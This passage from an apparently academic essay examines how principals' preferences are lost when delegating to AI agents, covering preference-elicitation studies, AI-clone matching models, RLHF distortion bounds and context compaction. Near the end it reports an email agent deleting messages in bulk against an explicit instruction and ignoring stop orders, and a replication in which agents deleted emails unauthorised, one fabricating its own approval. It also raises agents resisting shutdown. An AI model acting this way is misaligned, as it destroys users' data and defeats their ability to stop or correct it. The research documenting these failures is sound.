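The law's usual means of enforcement work poorly on AI agents. A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue him or damage his reputation, and that threat helps keep him honest. Kolt argues that fines and prison cannot deter software that does not value money or freedom. Giving an agent those values could backfire. If it cared about its own money, it would have the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control, and if it valued its freedom, it might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence, which incentives do not fix. Agents are also hard to monitor when they work faster and on a larger scale than people can check.

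*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* makes a more hopeful case for rewards, screening and monitoring, on the grounds that language models sometimes pursue their own goals. An agent with such goals might respond to incentives, but the designer would need to know those goals to choose a reward that worked.

Some safeguards in online shopping work without deterring the agent. Riedl and Desai point out that a bank can refuse a payment above the user's credit limit or reverse a charge she did not authorise. Such checks limit the damage from a bad purchase, but they do little if an agent deletes files or sends a confidential document to the wrong person.

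### Shared norms and penalties

Critics can object that implied terms work among people only because people share norms and face penalties for breaking them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give grounds for this objection when they describe a worker's common sense as knowledge of what her society will punish. An AI agent may lack that knowledge, and it has no wages or reputation of its own to lose.

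One reply is that language models have already absorbed many norms from text. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated the ability to read norms as something engineers had yet to build. Riedl and Desai note that today's models learn from large amounts of writing about everyday tasks, including product reviews and travel itineraries. They also claim that further training makes the models better at inferring what a request leaves out, but they do not test this. The claim is plausible for widely discussed matters such as long layovers, but less so for a company's unwritten rule against changing its systems on a Friday.

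The missing penalty matters less if the agent is loyal. A loyal agent has no reason to go against the principal's wishes, so it only has to know what she would mind. The worry about penalties therefore applies to agents that know a norm and disregard it, which is a different problem from specification loss. Training on human ratings resembles the built-in disapproval that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind, so it may also partly substitute for punishment, though how well it does so depends on the quality of the ratings.

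An experiment could test whether agents break a norm because they don't know it or because they disregard it. Researchers would give agents three versions of the box-moving task, one with an ordinary vase, one with urgent medical supplies and one with a sacred vase. Local people would judge each outcome, and the agents would separately predict those judgements. If the agents predicted wrongly, the critics would be right that the norms are not shared. If they predicted correctly but still broke the vase whenever their score depended on speed or nobody was checking, the problem would be the missing penalty.

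The tests should include the rules of an invented community, which no model could have seen in its training text, to find out whether agents can learn new norms or only recall familiar ones. Human workers should do the same tasks under the same instructions, since people also sometimes cause damage that their instructions didn't explicitly forbid.

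## The case that people cannot put their preferences into a usable summary

Most agents would follow shared norms and not book the 70-hour itinerary, but those norms don't show whether this traveller prefers A or B. That depends on how much she values her own time, which the agent can only learn from her. Some researchers doubt that people can describe such preferences well. If they are right, much of what a principal wants is lost before any software summarizes what she says.

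Economists distinguish stated preferences, which a person describes, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from her choices. In principle, a statement can be more precise than a choice. If the traveller once picked B over A and C, her choice shows only that she values an hour at between $10.71 and $425. The sentence "an hour is worth $20 to me" would settle every trade-off between fares and hours. But few travellers have such a number in mind, and fewer would think to write it down.

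### Written prompts and past choices

In early 2026, Ellis and Huang compared the two kinds of information in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each subject first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, which listed cash prizes and the probability of each. Subjects then had to spend at least a minute writing a prompt that told an AI agent how to choose for them in similar problems. While writing, they could look back at their choices and at figures such as each lottery's average payment. Part of their pay depended on lotteries the agent chose for them, so they had a reason to write a good prompt. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agent.

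Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different information about each subject.

| What the agent knew about the subject | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 per cent |
| The subject's own prompt | 71 per cent |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 past choices | 73 per cent |
| The 13 past choices | 74 per cent |

Two past choices from the more difficult problems were enough for the agent to do as well as it did with the prompt. With two choices from easy problems, it reached only 68 per cent. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75 per cent, so the agent was probably not missing much in the data.

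The three-point gap between prompts and choices is statistically solid but small. Out of 13 new choices, the agent got about 8.5 right with no information, 9.2 with the prompt and 9.6 with past choices. The prompts therefore improved accuracy about two thirds as much as past choices did.

A match rate also differs from regret because it counts every wrong prediction equally. On the hard problems, the two lotteries were often close in average value, so a wrong pick may have cost the subject little. On the easy ones, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average. The agent matched 99 per cent of choices on the easy problems when it used past choices, and 95 per cent when it used prompts. Mistakes on these problems were rare, but each probably cost the subject more.

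### Where the prompts fall short

The prompts Claude wrote contained no information beyond the subject's own 13 choices, yet they did nearly as well as the choices themselves. So a written description can convey most of what the choices show, and the hard part is writing it. The human prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. "Highest" and "chance" were five times as frequent in the human prompts as in Claude's, and "expected" and "value" were seven times as frequent in Claude's as in the human ones. A rule that sounds clear, such as "take the highest chance of winning" (an invented example), would lead an agent that follows it literally to prefer a 90 per cent chance of $5 to an 80 per cent chance of $50.

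When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote reached only 71 per cent, no better than people's. The same model reached 74 per cent when it read Claude's prompts. The experiment can't separate people who couldn't describe their preferences from people who didn't care to write more than forty words. Subjects whose prompts resembled Claude's had a smaller gap between the two channels, but the resemblance explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in that gap.

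Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Suppose a person chooses between a guaranteed prize and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. She then chooses between a 25 per cent chance of the first prize and a 20 per cent chance of the second. The second problem is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so by the standard theory of choice under risk, she should prefer the same prize in both. But many people choose the guaranteed prize in the first problem and the chance of the larger prize in the second. If such a person writes "I like to play it safe", an agent acting on that summary will probably make the wrong choice for her in the second problem.

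The lotteries gave each subject four chances to show a reversal of this kind. Among subjects who showed none, prompts and past choices did about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points with prompts and 2.6 points with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with more reversals have preferences with more dimensions, which they can combine when choosing without having to name them. Carelessness is another possible explanation, since a person who clicks at random will show reversals and may also write a poor prompt. However, the pattern held after controls that included a short IQ test.

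Subjects were also poor judges of whether their past choices or their prompts would serve them better. Past choices worked better for 46 per cent and prompts for 28 per cent, with the rest tied. Before making the new choices, each subject decided which of the two an agent should use. Leaving out the ties, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Most picked the agent they believed was at least as good, but those beliefs were often wrong.

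Even when an agent has both kinds of information, the same pair of summaries can lead to different actions depending on the model. When the two summaries led to different predictions, Claude's choice matched the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4's matched it 49 per cent of the time.

Lotteries leave a lot untested because they differ only in prizes and probabilities, with no side constraints such as a wish to avoid a particular airline. The new problems also closely resembled the old ones, which favours past choices. An agent may learn from a traveller's last 13 bookings what she pays to save an hour, but it won't learn about a visa requirement that has never come up, which she could state in one written sentence.

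The experiment also treats a subject's own later choices as the correct answer. Someone who always clicks on the cheapest fare and then hates the journey might tell an agent to stop her from doing it again. Her prompt would then be a better guide for the agent than her past bookings. Ellis and Huang leave cases where people choose impulsively or say what sounds respectable to future work.

### Interviews and digital twins

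Other researchers have tested much broader descriptions of a person. In this literature, a digital twin is a language model given information about one person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. A model, originally GPT-4o, then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes and behaviour. Its predictions matched those answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. The figure was 83 per cent when the model used a machine-written summary of the interview instead of the transcript, and 70 per cent when it used a short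 paragraph that participants wrote about themselves.

A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out survey questions that the interview had asked directly. Its figures measure plain accuracy and show the same pattern.

| What the model received | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| A paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7 per cent |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4 per cent |
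| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1 per cent |
| A machine summary of the interview | 68.7 per cent |
| The full interview | 69.4 per cent |
| The interview and her other survey answers | 72.8 per cent |
| (The person herself, two weeks later) | 79.5 per cent |

Summarising the interview lowered the score by less than one point, and discarding four fifths of it at random lowered the score by little more than two. The paragraphs that people wrote about themselves were no more useful than their age, gender, race, ideology and party. This is better evidence than the lottery experiment that people cannot summarise their own preferences, because the self-written paragraphs lose nearly everything that the interview adds. It is still not quite a test of delegation, because the participants were describing themselves in general, whereas someone writing a prompt usually has a task in mind and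 can stick to what matters for it.

The interviews worked even though they didn't contain most of the answers. They stated a person's answer to only about one question in ten, and stated or implied it for about four in ten. The model inferred much of the rest, for instance that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The advantage disappeared when Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games with real money. In one, they decided how much of $5 to share with another participant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 with the interview. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gives an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices shifted by 0.21 between sessions. The interviews gave the model a basis for inferring a person's choice in only about 5 per cent of cases. A long self-description that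 doesn't mention how a person treats money may therefore be little help to an agent that spends money for her.

Studies of survey-based twins have found similar accuracy but agree less about summaries. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put 500 questions to 2,058 people and tested twins on questions the twins had not been given. The twins were 71.7 per cent accurate with a person's full answers and 68.0 per cent accurate with a summary. When people answered the questions again, their agreement with their earlier answers was 81.7 per cent.

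Scores like these can make a twin look better than it is. For answers on a numerical scale, accuracy here means 1 minus the distance between the predicted and true answers, as a share of the scale's range. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, a twin that always predicts the midpoint scores 75 per cent without using any information about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports similar accuracies of 74.8 per cent with full personal data, 74.6 per cent with demographics only and 73.4 per cent with no personal data. Full data improved the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, so it helped to tell people apart, but the correlation stayed modest.

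The shortfall is probably largest for people with unusual wishes. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia (2026) built twins of Dutch panel members from their earlier survey answers. The twins did best on questions where people varied little and for respondents with common patterns of answers, and worst on subjective questions and rare responses. A twin of the traveller who values an hour at $500 could easily book as if she valued her time as most people do.

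One recent result suggests otherwise. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) used the *Twin-2K-500* data to predict whether people would buy a product at a given price, such as a box of juice pouches for $9.43. It replaced the full survey transcript with a short profile and a set of rules for when each trait in it mattered. The profile was based on seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands. Accuracy rose from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent against people's first answers and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent against their answers when asked again. Larger models given the full transcript were not detectably more accurate than the model given the short profile.

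So a summary can be better than the record it comes from, because it directs a weak reader to the relevant parts. But the test covered only 30 people and 20 products, and 62 per cent is still low for a yes-or-no question on which people repeated their own answers 85 per cent of the time. Deng and colleagues also needed 400 purchase answers from other people to find the profile. Someone writing a prompt has no such data to show which of her traits will matter.

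### Searching with an imperfect copy

An agent with an imperfect description of its principal can still consider far more options than the principal can. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) asks whether this wider search makes up for the errors in the description. The main example is a dating platform where AI clones of the users meet each other, and the model also applies to a family that describes its ideal home to an AI system instead of visiting houses.

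In the model, each person is a point with *k* coordinates, one for each attribute. The person searching is at the centre, and everyone else is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 around her. She wants a partner as close to her as possible. She can meet *m* people at random and choose the closest, or let the platform pick the person whose clone is closest to her own. Each clone is the person's point with a random error of standard deviation *σ* added to each coordinate.

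With a single attribute, other people's distances from her are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all *m* people she meets are farther away than *r* is (1 − *r*)^*m*, and adding up these chances over all values of *r* gives an expected distance to the closest of

1/(*m* + 1).

The average distance between her and the closest person she meets is 0.5 after one meeting and 0.2 after four. The platform does best when it has enough candidates to find a clone that exactly matches hers. But the two clones may match only because their errors cancel out the real difference between the two people. The expected true distance is the average size of the combined error, which has standard deviation √2·*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of each clone's error. For *σ* = 0.1, this distance is about 0.113. Seven meetings give 0.125 and eight give 0.111, so she finds a closer match on average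 from eight meetings than from an unlimited search over clones. If *σ* is 0.05, she needs 17 meetings to do better than the search.

Unlike in the flight example, more candidates never hurt her in this model, because a closer match between clones always indicates a closer match between people on average. But the benefit is limited. Liang proves that for any number of attributes, some finite number of meetings gives a better expected match than a platform of any size. Better clones can bring the expected distance arbitrarily close to zero.

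Only part of this loss is specification loss, because half of the error variance comes from the candidates' clones, which reflects ignorance about the options rather than about the principal. If the candidates' clones were perfect and only her own had errors, the expected distance at *σ* = 0.1 would fall to about 0.080, and it would take 12 meetings to do better.

### Why two meetings can be enough

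Liang's best-known result is that, with enough attributes, meeting just two people beats a platform of any size. It depends on the geometry of many dimensions. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only about one person in 38,000 lies within 0.9 of the centre. Nearly everyone is almost equally far away, and the expected distance to a random person is *k*/(*k* + 1), or 0.990. Choosing the better of two people improves on that by

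*k*/((2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)),

which is roughly 1/(2*k*).

Meanwhile, the clones' errors add up across attributes. With *σ* = 0.05 and 300 attributes, the combined error has a typical length of 1.2, more than the distance between the searcher and anyone else. Even if two clones match perfectly, the person behind the matching clone is then nearly a random draw. Liang proves that the platform's advantage over a random draw shrinks faster than 1/*k*, so the small advantage of a second meeting eventually exceeds it.

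Her simulation with 10,000 candidates shows where this happens. She gives the error variance as 0.05, but the simulated distances fit a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Attributes | Random person | Better of two meetings | Best of 10,000 clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.868 | 0.366 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9849 | 0.9818 |
| 150 | 0.9934 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 |
| 300 | 0.9967 | 0.9951 | 0.9959 |

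The platform does far better than two meetings when there are 10 attributes, and the two methods are level at about 150. Beyond that, two meetings do better, but by no more than about a thousandth, and they still leave the searcher almost as far from her match as picking a stranger would. The result mainly shows how little either method achieves when people differ in hundreds of independent ways.

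### What the model takes for granted

The theorem also depends on assuming that the error variance on each attribute stays the same as attributes are added, while the variance of people's true values shrinks. In a ball of fixed radius, the true values have a variance of 1/(*k* + 2) on each of *k* attributes, which is 0.33 with one attribute, 0.0098 with 100 and 0.001 with 1,000. With *σ* = 0.1, the combined error of two clones has a variance of 0.02 on each attribute, which is small beside 0.33 but twenty times as large as 0.001. The clones therefore become useless because of this assumption, whether or not real clones would.

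Suppose instead that the error variance of each clone also shrinks, to *s*²/*k* per attribute. The total error then stays about the same however many attributes there are, and the distance to a perfectly matching clone's owner approaches √2·*s*, or 0.42 if *s* is 0.3. The expected distance after any fixed number of meetings still approaches 1. The conclusion therefore reverses, although people are just as complex as before, and with enough attributes, unlimited search over clones beats any fixed number of meetings if *s* is below about 0.71.

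But real platforms have a limited number of candidates. With 100 attributes, even perfect clones of 10,000 people would give an expected distance of about 0.91, because nobody in a group that size is likely to be much closer. If the number of candidates stays fixed while attributes multiply, two meetings still eventually produce a better match, even with the shrinking errors. This is because the errors make candidates' apparent distances vary in proportion to 1/√*k*, while their true distances vary only in proportion to 1/*k*.

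Which assumption is more realistic depends on how a clone learns. If a fixed amount of data has to cover more and more unrelated traits, there is less data for each, as in the example of ten bits spread over a hundred dials. Errors per trait would then not shrink. If the traits are related, information about one also helps predict others. Park and colleagues found that interviews predicted five broad personality traits with an average correlation of 0.83, so interviews carry substantial information about at least those traits. For choices in the economic games, the correlation was only about 0.5.

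Liang acknowledges that the result matters less if a few attributes determine a good match, though she cites studies suggesting that romantic compatibility doesn't work this way. A few attributes probably are enough for choosing a flight, and choosing a home may fall somewhere in between. The model also assumes that one meeting reveals exactly how compatible two people are. This may favor the human side, since people can misjudge a house after two viewings or a job candidate after one interview. If first impressions are also noisy, it takes more meetings to beat the clones, and with enough noise no number of meetings would be enough.

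## What is lost when many people's preferences become one objective

Each clone in Liang's model describes one person. The developer of a public chatbot has millions of principals and usually trains the system to maximise a single score for all of them. Even if everyone reported their preferences accurately, combining the reports into one score would lose information.

The usual way to build such a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that raters are more likely to prefer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty (the KL penalty) for moving away from the original version (the reference model). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social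 Choice Perspectives* that this method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion.

When a rater picks one of two answers, her choice doesn't show how strongly she prefers that answer. Pooling many raters' choices also hides who holds which preference. If an answer wins half its comparisons, the raters may all be indifferent, or two equal groups may strongly disagree. Optimising too hard against a reward learned from these choices can do further damage, but both kinds of information are already missing from the reward.

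### The distortion ratio

Suppose three people have to share one answer.

| Person | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.66 |

A wins the vote by two to one, although B has a much higher average utility. The distortion ratio is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option chosen, which here is 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. A ratio of 1 would mean that the vote had chosen an option with the highest achievable average utility. A loyal agent given only the result of the vote would also choose A, so the 0.32 of average utility that the group loses is specification loss.

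Votes alone don't limit how large the ratio can be. If the first two people valued A at 0.01 and B at 0, they would vote the same way, but the ratio would be 50.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

People don't always choose consistently, and their inconsistency carries some information about strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a user with utilities *u* between 0 and 1 prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

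σ(*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^−*t*).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each user separately. The parameter *β* measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At *β* = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and as *β* grows people come closer to always choosing the answer they value more. If people pick the worst answer over the best one 1 per cent of the time, *β* is about 4.6.

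At that value, the two people with a slight preference for A would pick it only 52 per cent of the time, while the third would pick it 1 per cent of the time. A would win about 35 per cent of all comparisons, so B would have the majority. A would regain its majority only if *β* were above about 55, where people with a utility gap of just 0.02 would pick the option they prefer more than three times out of four.

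The chance that someone chooses an answer rises with its advantage in utility, but the curve flattens as it approaches 100 per cent. The share of comparisons an answer wins therefore does not reveal its average advantage, as it would if the chance rose in a straight line. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives an example in which 70 per cent of users slightly prefer one option and 30 per cent strongly prefer the other. If *β* = 1 and the majority values its option one unit more than the other, its members pick it 73 per cent of the time. That option therefore wins at least 51 per cent of all comparisons, and RLHF selects it whether the minority would lose ten units or ten thousand.

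Halpern and colleagues report that, before training, developers often reduce the judgements on each pair to the majority's choice, so a 51 per cent win counts the same as a 99 per cent win.

### The best possible guarantee

Gölz and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable when each user gives one comparison, even with unlimited users. We can illustrate the population in their proof with numbers for *β* = 4.6. About 2.3 per cent of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 97.7 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The votes then split evenly between any two answers, so the data can't be used to tell which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of 0.0229, and each of the others has 0.0098. With many answers to choose from, any method will nearly always choose one of the others, and the special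 answer's average utility is about 2.34 times as high.

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches this limit in every case. It uses no reward score and treats training as a game between two policies, which are rules for how often to give each answer. Each policy produces an answer, and a randomly chosen user picks one of the two answers. The method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. If one answer beats all the others, the policy always gives it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy gives each of the three some of the time.

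Such a policy wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. That limits how much worse it can be for users, since a much better rival would usually win more than half. The flattening curve leaves room for some loss, and its size depends on how much steeper the curve is at zero than on average between 0 and *β*. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion ratio is at most

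(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*)/(1 − e^−*β*),

which they also write as (1/2 + o(1))*β*, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as *β* grows. No method can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per user.

Without a limit on how far the model can move from the reference model, RLHF settles on the answer with the highest Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins against the others in the data. This rule's worst-case ratio is at most the square of the Nash learning bound. For large *β*, it is at least about *β*, which is twice the Nash learning bound.

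| Chance of picking a worst answer over a best one | *β* | Bound for Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF, no reference limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1 per cent | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1 per cent | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More reliable raters make the guarantee weaker, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one option to another. Developers still have reason to avoid careless raters, because learning anything takes far more comparisons when every choice is close to a coin flip.

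### When training must stay near a reference model

Gölz and colleagues prove that when the policy has to stay close to the reference model, RLHF's distortion ratio can grow exponentially with *β*, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. The following numbers illustrate their construction at *β* = 4.6.

| Answer | Utility for 4 per cent of users | Utility for 96 per cent | Average | Wins against *c* |
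|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 4.4 per cent |
| *b* | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.9 per cent |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0.96 | |

Suppose *c* makes up 99.9 per cent of the answers that developers show to raters. Nearly every comparison involving *a* or *b* is then against *c*, and *b* does slightly better than *a* in those because a few people like it very much. The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*. This would do no harm if the system could answer *c*. But suppose the reference model gives *a* and *b* equally often, and gives *c* so rarely that the limit on how far training can move the system from the reference model rules *c* out. RLHF then moves the system towards *b*, although *a* has nearly five times the average utility of *b*. Nash learning would move it towards *a*, which beats *b* in 69 per cent of direct comparisons.

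The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and RLHF goes wrong because of the choice of answers they see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, also depends on that choice. Gölz and colleagues add that RLHF's ratio can be unbounded at any *β* if developers don't draw the two answers in each pair independently.

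The earlier paper left open how RLHF performs when the answers in the comparison data come from the reference model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, largely settles this in RLHF's favour. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The follow-up studies a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, and finds that it comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when the comparison data matches the reference model. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the two. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to *βB*, where *B* bounds the logarithm of how much more or less common an answer is in the comparison data than in the reference model's output.

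So the exponential result is better understood as a risk from the data than as a flaw in RLHF itself. The risk is lower for a developer who collects comparisons on the current model's own answers than for one who reuses comparisons collected for a different model.

### Average utility as the standard

All these results use average utility to measure how good a policy is, which assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same for one person as for another. A defender of majority voting could reject that assumption and argue that the third person in the first example should not outvote the other two by caring more.

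Other critics accept comparing utilities between people but object to averaging them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first answer scores higher under a standard that multiplies people's utilities together, because multiplying gives more weight to those who get little. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility necessary but not sufficient. But Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per rater can't identify which of two answers is better under a more egalitarian standard.

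The distortion ratio also leaves out the loss from giving everyone the same policy. Suppose half the users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any single policy gives an average value of 0.5, so its ratio is a perfect 1. A system that knew each user's type could give everyone their favourite, for an average of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives this example, and uses what a system knows about its users, such as their settings and custom instructions, to adapt its answers to groups.

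Their method learns one policy whose answers depend on the groups a user belongs to. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it eventually gives every group the guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give, the ratio for that group approaches 1. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and a minority left off the list gets no guarantee of its own. Small groups also need more data.

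### Worst cases and typical data

The populations in these proofs are artificial, since few real questions divide people into a tiny minority who care intensely and a majority who barely care about anything. Gölz and colleagues consider even the worst-case ratio of 2.34 quite reasonable.

Brodkey and colleagues provide one of the few measurements on human ratings. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the result on held-out ratings. For the group that fared worst, the ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method. These losses are much smaller than the worst case, but people may differ less over four coffees than over political or medical questions.

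The bounds could also be too optimistic. They cover one prompt at a time and let every answer have its own score, whereas a real reward model must score all answers to all prompts with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that even a simple model of this kind can rank one answer above another when every rater prefers the second, because misranking that pair lets the model fit the rest of the data better.

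### Asking for more than one choice

Developers could reduce the loss by collecting slightly more data from each rater. Suppose an answer wins half its comparisons, and developers ask everyone the same question again. Indifferent people who choose at random will repeat their choice about half the time, while members of two committed camps will nearly always repeat theirs. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that repeat questions reveal whether the disagreement is stable, while an option to abstain reveals how many people had no preference but had to pick when they couldn't abstain. Developers need both kinds of data to decide whether to average out the disagreement, adapt to each user or ask users what they want.

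According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough, under mild conditions, to work out the full mix of preferences in the population. But the training method has to take into account that the same person made both choices. RLHF and Nash learning only count wins and losses, and Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to both methods no matter how many comparisons each user gives.

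Recording how long raters take to choose would require no extra questions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a psychological model in which a person weighs two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. People tend to decide sooner when the difference in utility is larger. They prove that choices and response times together are enough to identify the average difference in utility, even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. In tests on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later rewards, their method approached the correct average, while methods that used only choices stayed biased however much data they had.

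The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a hasty person would look like someone with strong preferences. Raters who compare two long answers also spend much of their time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. Nobody can yet apply the method to the standard datasets for training language models, because those datasets don't record response times.

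## What automatic summaries of instructions keep and drop

Developers lose information about raters' preferences before they finish training a system. An agent can also lose a principal's instructions halfway through a job, when software compacts its working history into a summary. Measurements from 2026 suggest that these summaries mostly keep what the agent should produce, but lose much more of what the principal said about how to work and what to leave alone.

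### How compaction works

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent's window starts with the principal's request and fills up as the agent works, because its messages, tool calls and their results all stay there. Reading a few hundred emails can add more than 100,000 tokens.

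*Slipstream* (2026) describes what usually happens when an agent's record gets too long. The agent pauses while a language model, usually the same one that does the work, writes a summary. The agent then resumes with the summary in place of the record.

Developers choose when an agent's record is summarized. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Compaction* describes triggering a summary once the conversation exceeds a set number of tokens. A low threshold keeps the record short, but *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that it also brings more pauses and a greater risk of losing information. With a higher threshold the record grows longer, and models become less accurate as it grows, even if everything relevant is still in it. Some systems instead compact at fixed intervals, which often interrupts a subtask and erases information the agent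 still needs, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026).

A long job may involve many compactions. Each later summary covers the previous summary and the work done since (*RECAP*, 2026). If the first summary omits an instruction, the second can include it only if the principal has repeated it or the agent has come across it again, for example in a file.

### Why the goal tends to survive

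AWS's *Compaction* reproduces the default prompt for the summarising model, in which the purpose of the summary is "to provide continuity" so that work on the task can continue. To continue, the agent needs to know the goal, the current state of the work and the next step.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tell Sarah he will be late, and to show him the draft before sending anything from now on. Telling Sarah is the goal, and showing him drafts is a side constraint that also applies to later emails. To extend the paper's example, suppose the summary reads "Sarah informed; next, reply to Tom". The agent can continue the task, but it will send Tom's email without showing the user the draft.

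*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule, though perhaps not correctly, so it may leave the rule out. Training may not fix this. *RECAP* notes that when developers train an agent to write its own summaries, the final reward judges them only indirectly, through success at the task. If the reward ignores a rule, a summary that omits the rule can earn as much as one that keeps it. In rate-regret theory, such a summary is efficient only because the measure of regret ignores broken rules.

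### An email agent that did not wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

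Yue said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run successfully for weeks on a test inbox. If Yue is right, the test inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so further testing on it would not have revealed the problem.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue herself. A lost instruction would explain why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored new orders to stop. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent later told Yue that it remembered her rule and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence that it still had the rule, because she had just complained that it was deleting emails without her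 approval, and a language model can turn such a complaint into a plausible confession. But if the agent did have the rule all along, the incident was not specification loss.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the incident in a simulation. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 emails and almost the same instruction. The agent could list, read and delete messages, with no safeguard against deletion except the instruction. When the record passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using OpenClaw's prompt. The agent then received a scripted message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise it to delete anything.

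| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary included the instruction (8 per cent).

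Restating the instruction prevented more than half of the failures, which suggests that its absence caused them. In the remaining 13, the agent disregarded an instruction it had. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool. Compaction may still have contributed to these failures, because a summary can also change the goal. In the session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

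Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to the point of compaction and continued each one five times with different wording. The 100 continuations therefore depend on only 20 summaries, all written by one model about one mailbox.

### How often a rule survives

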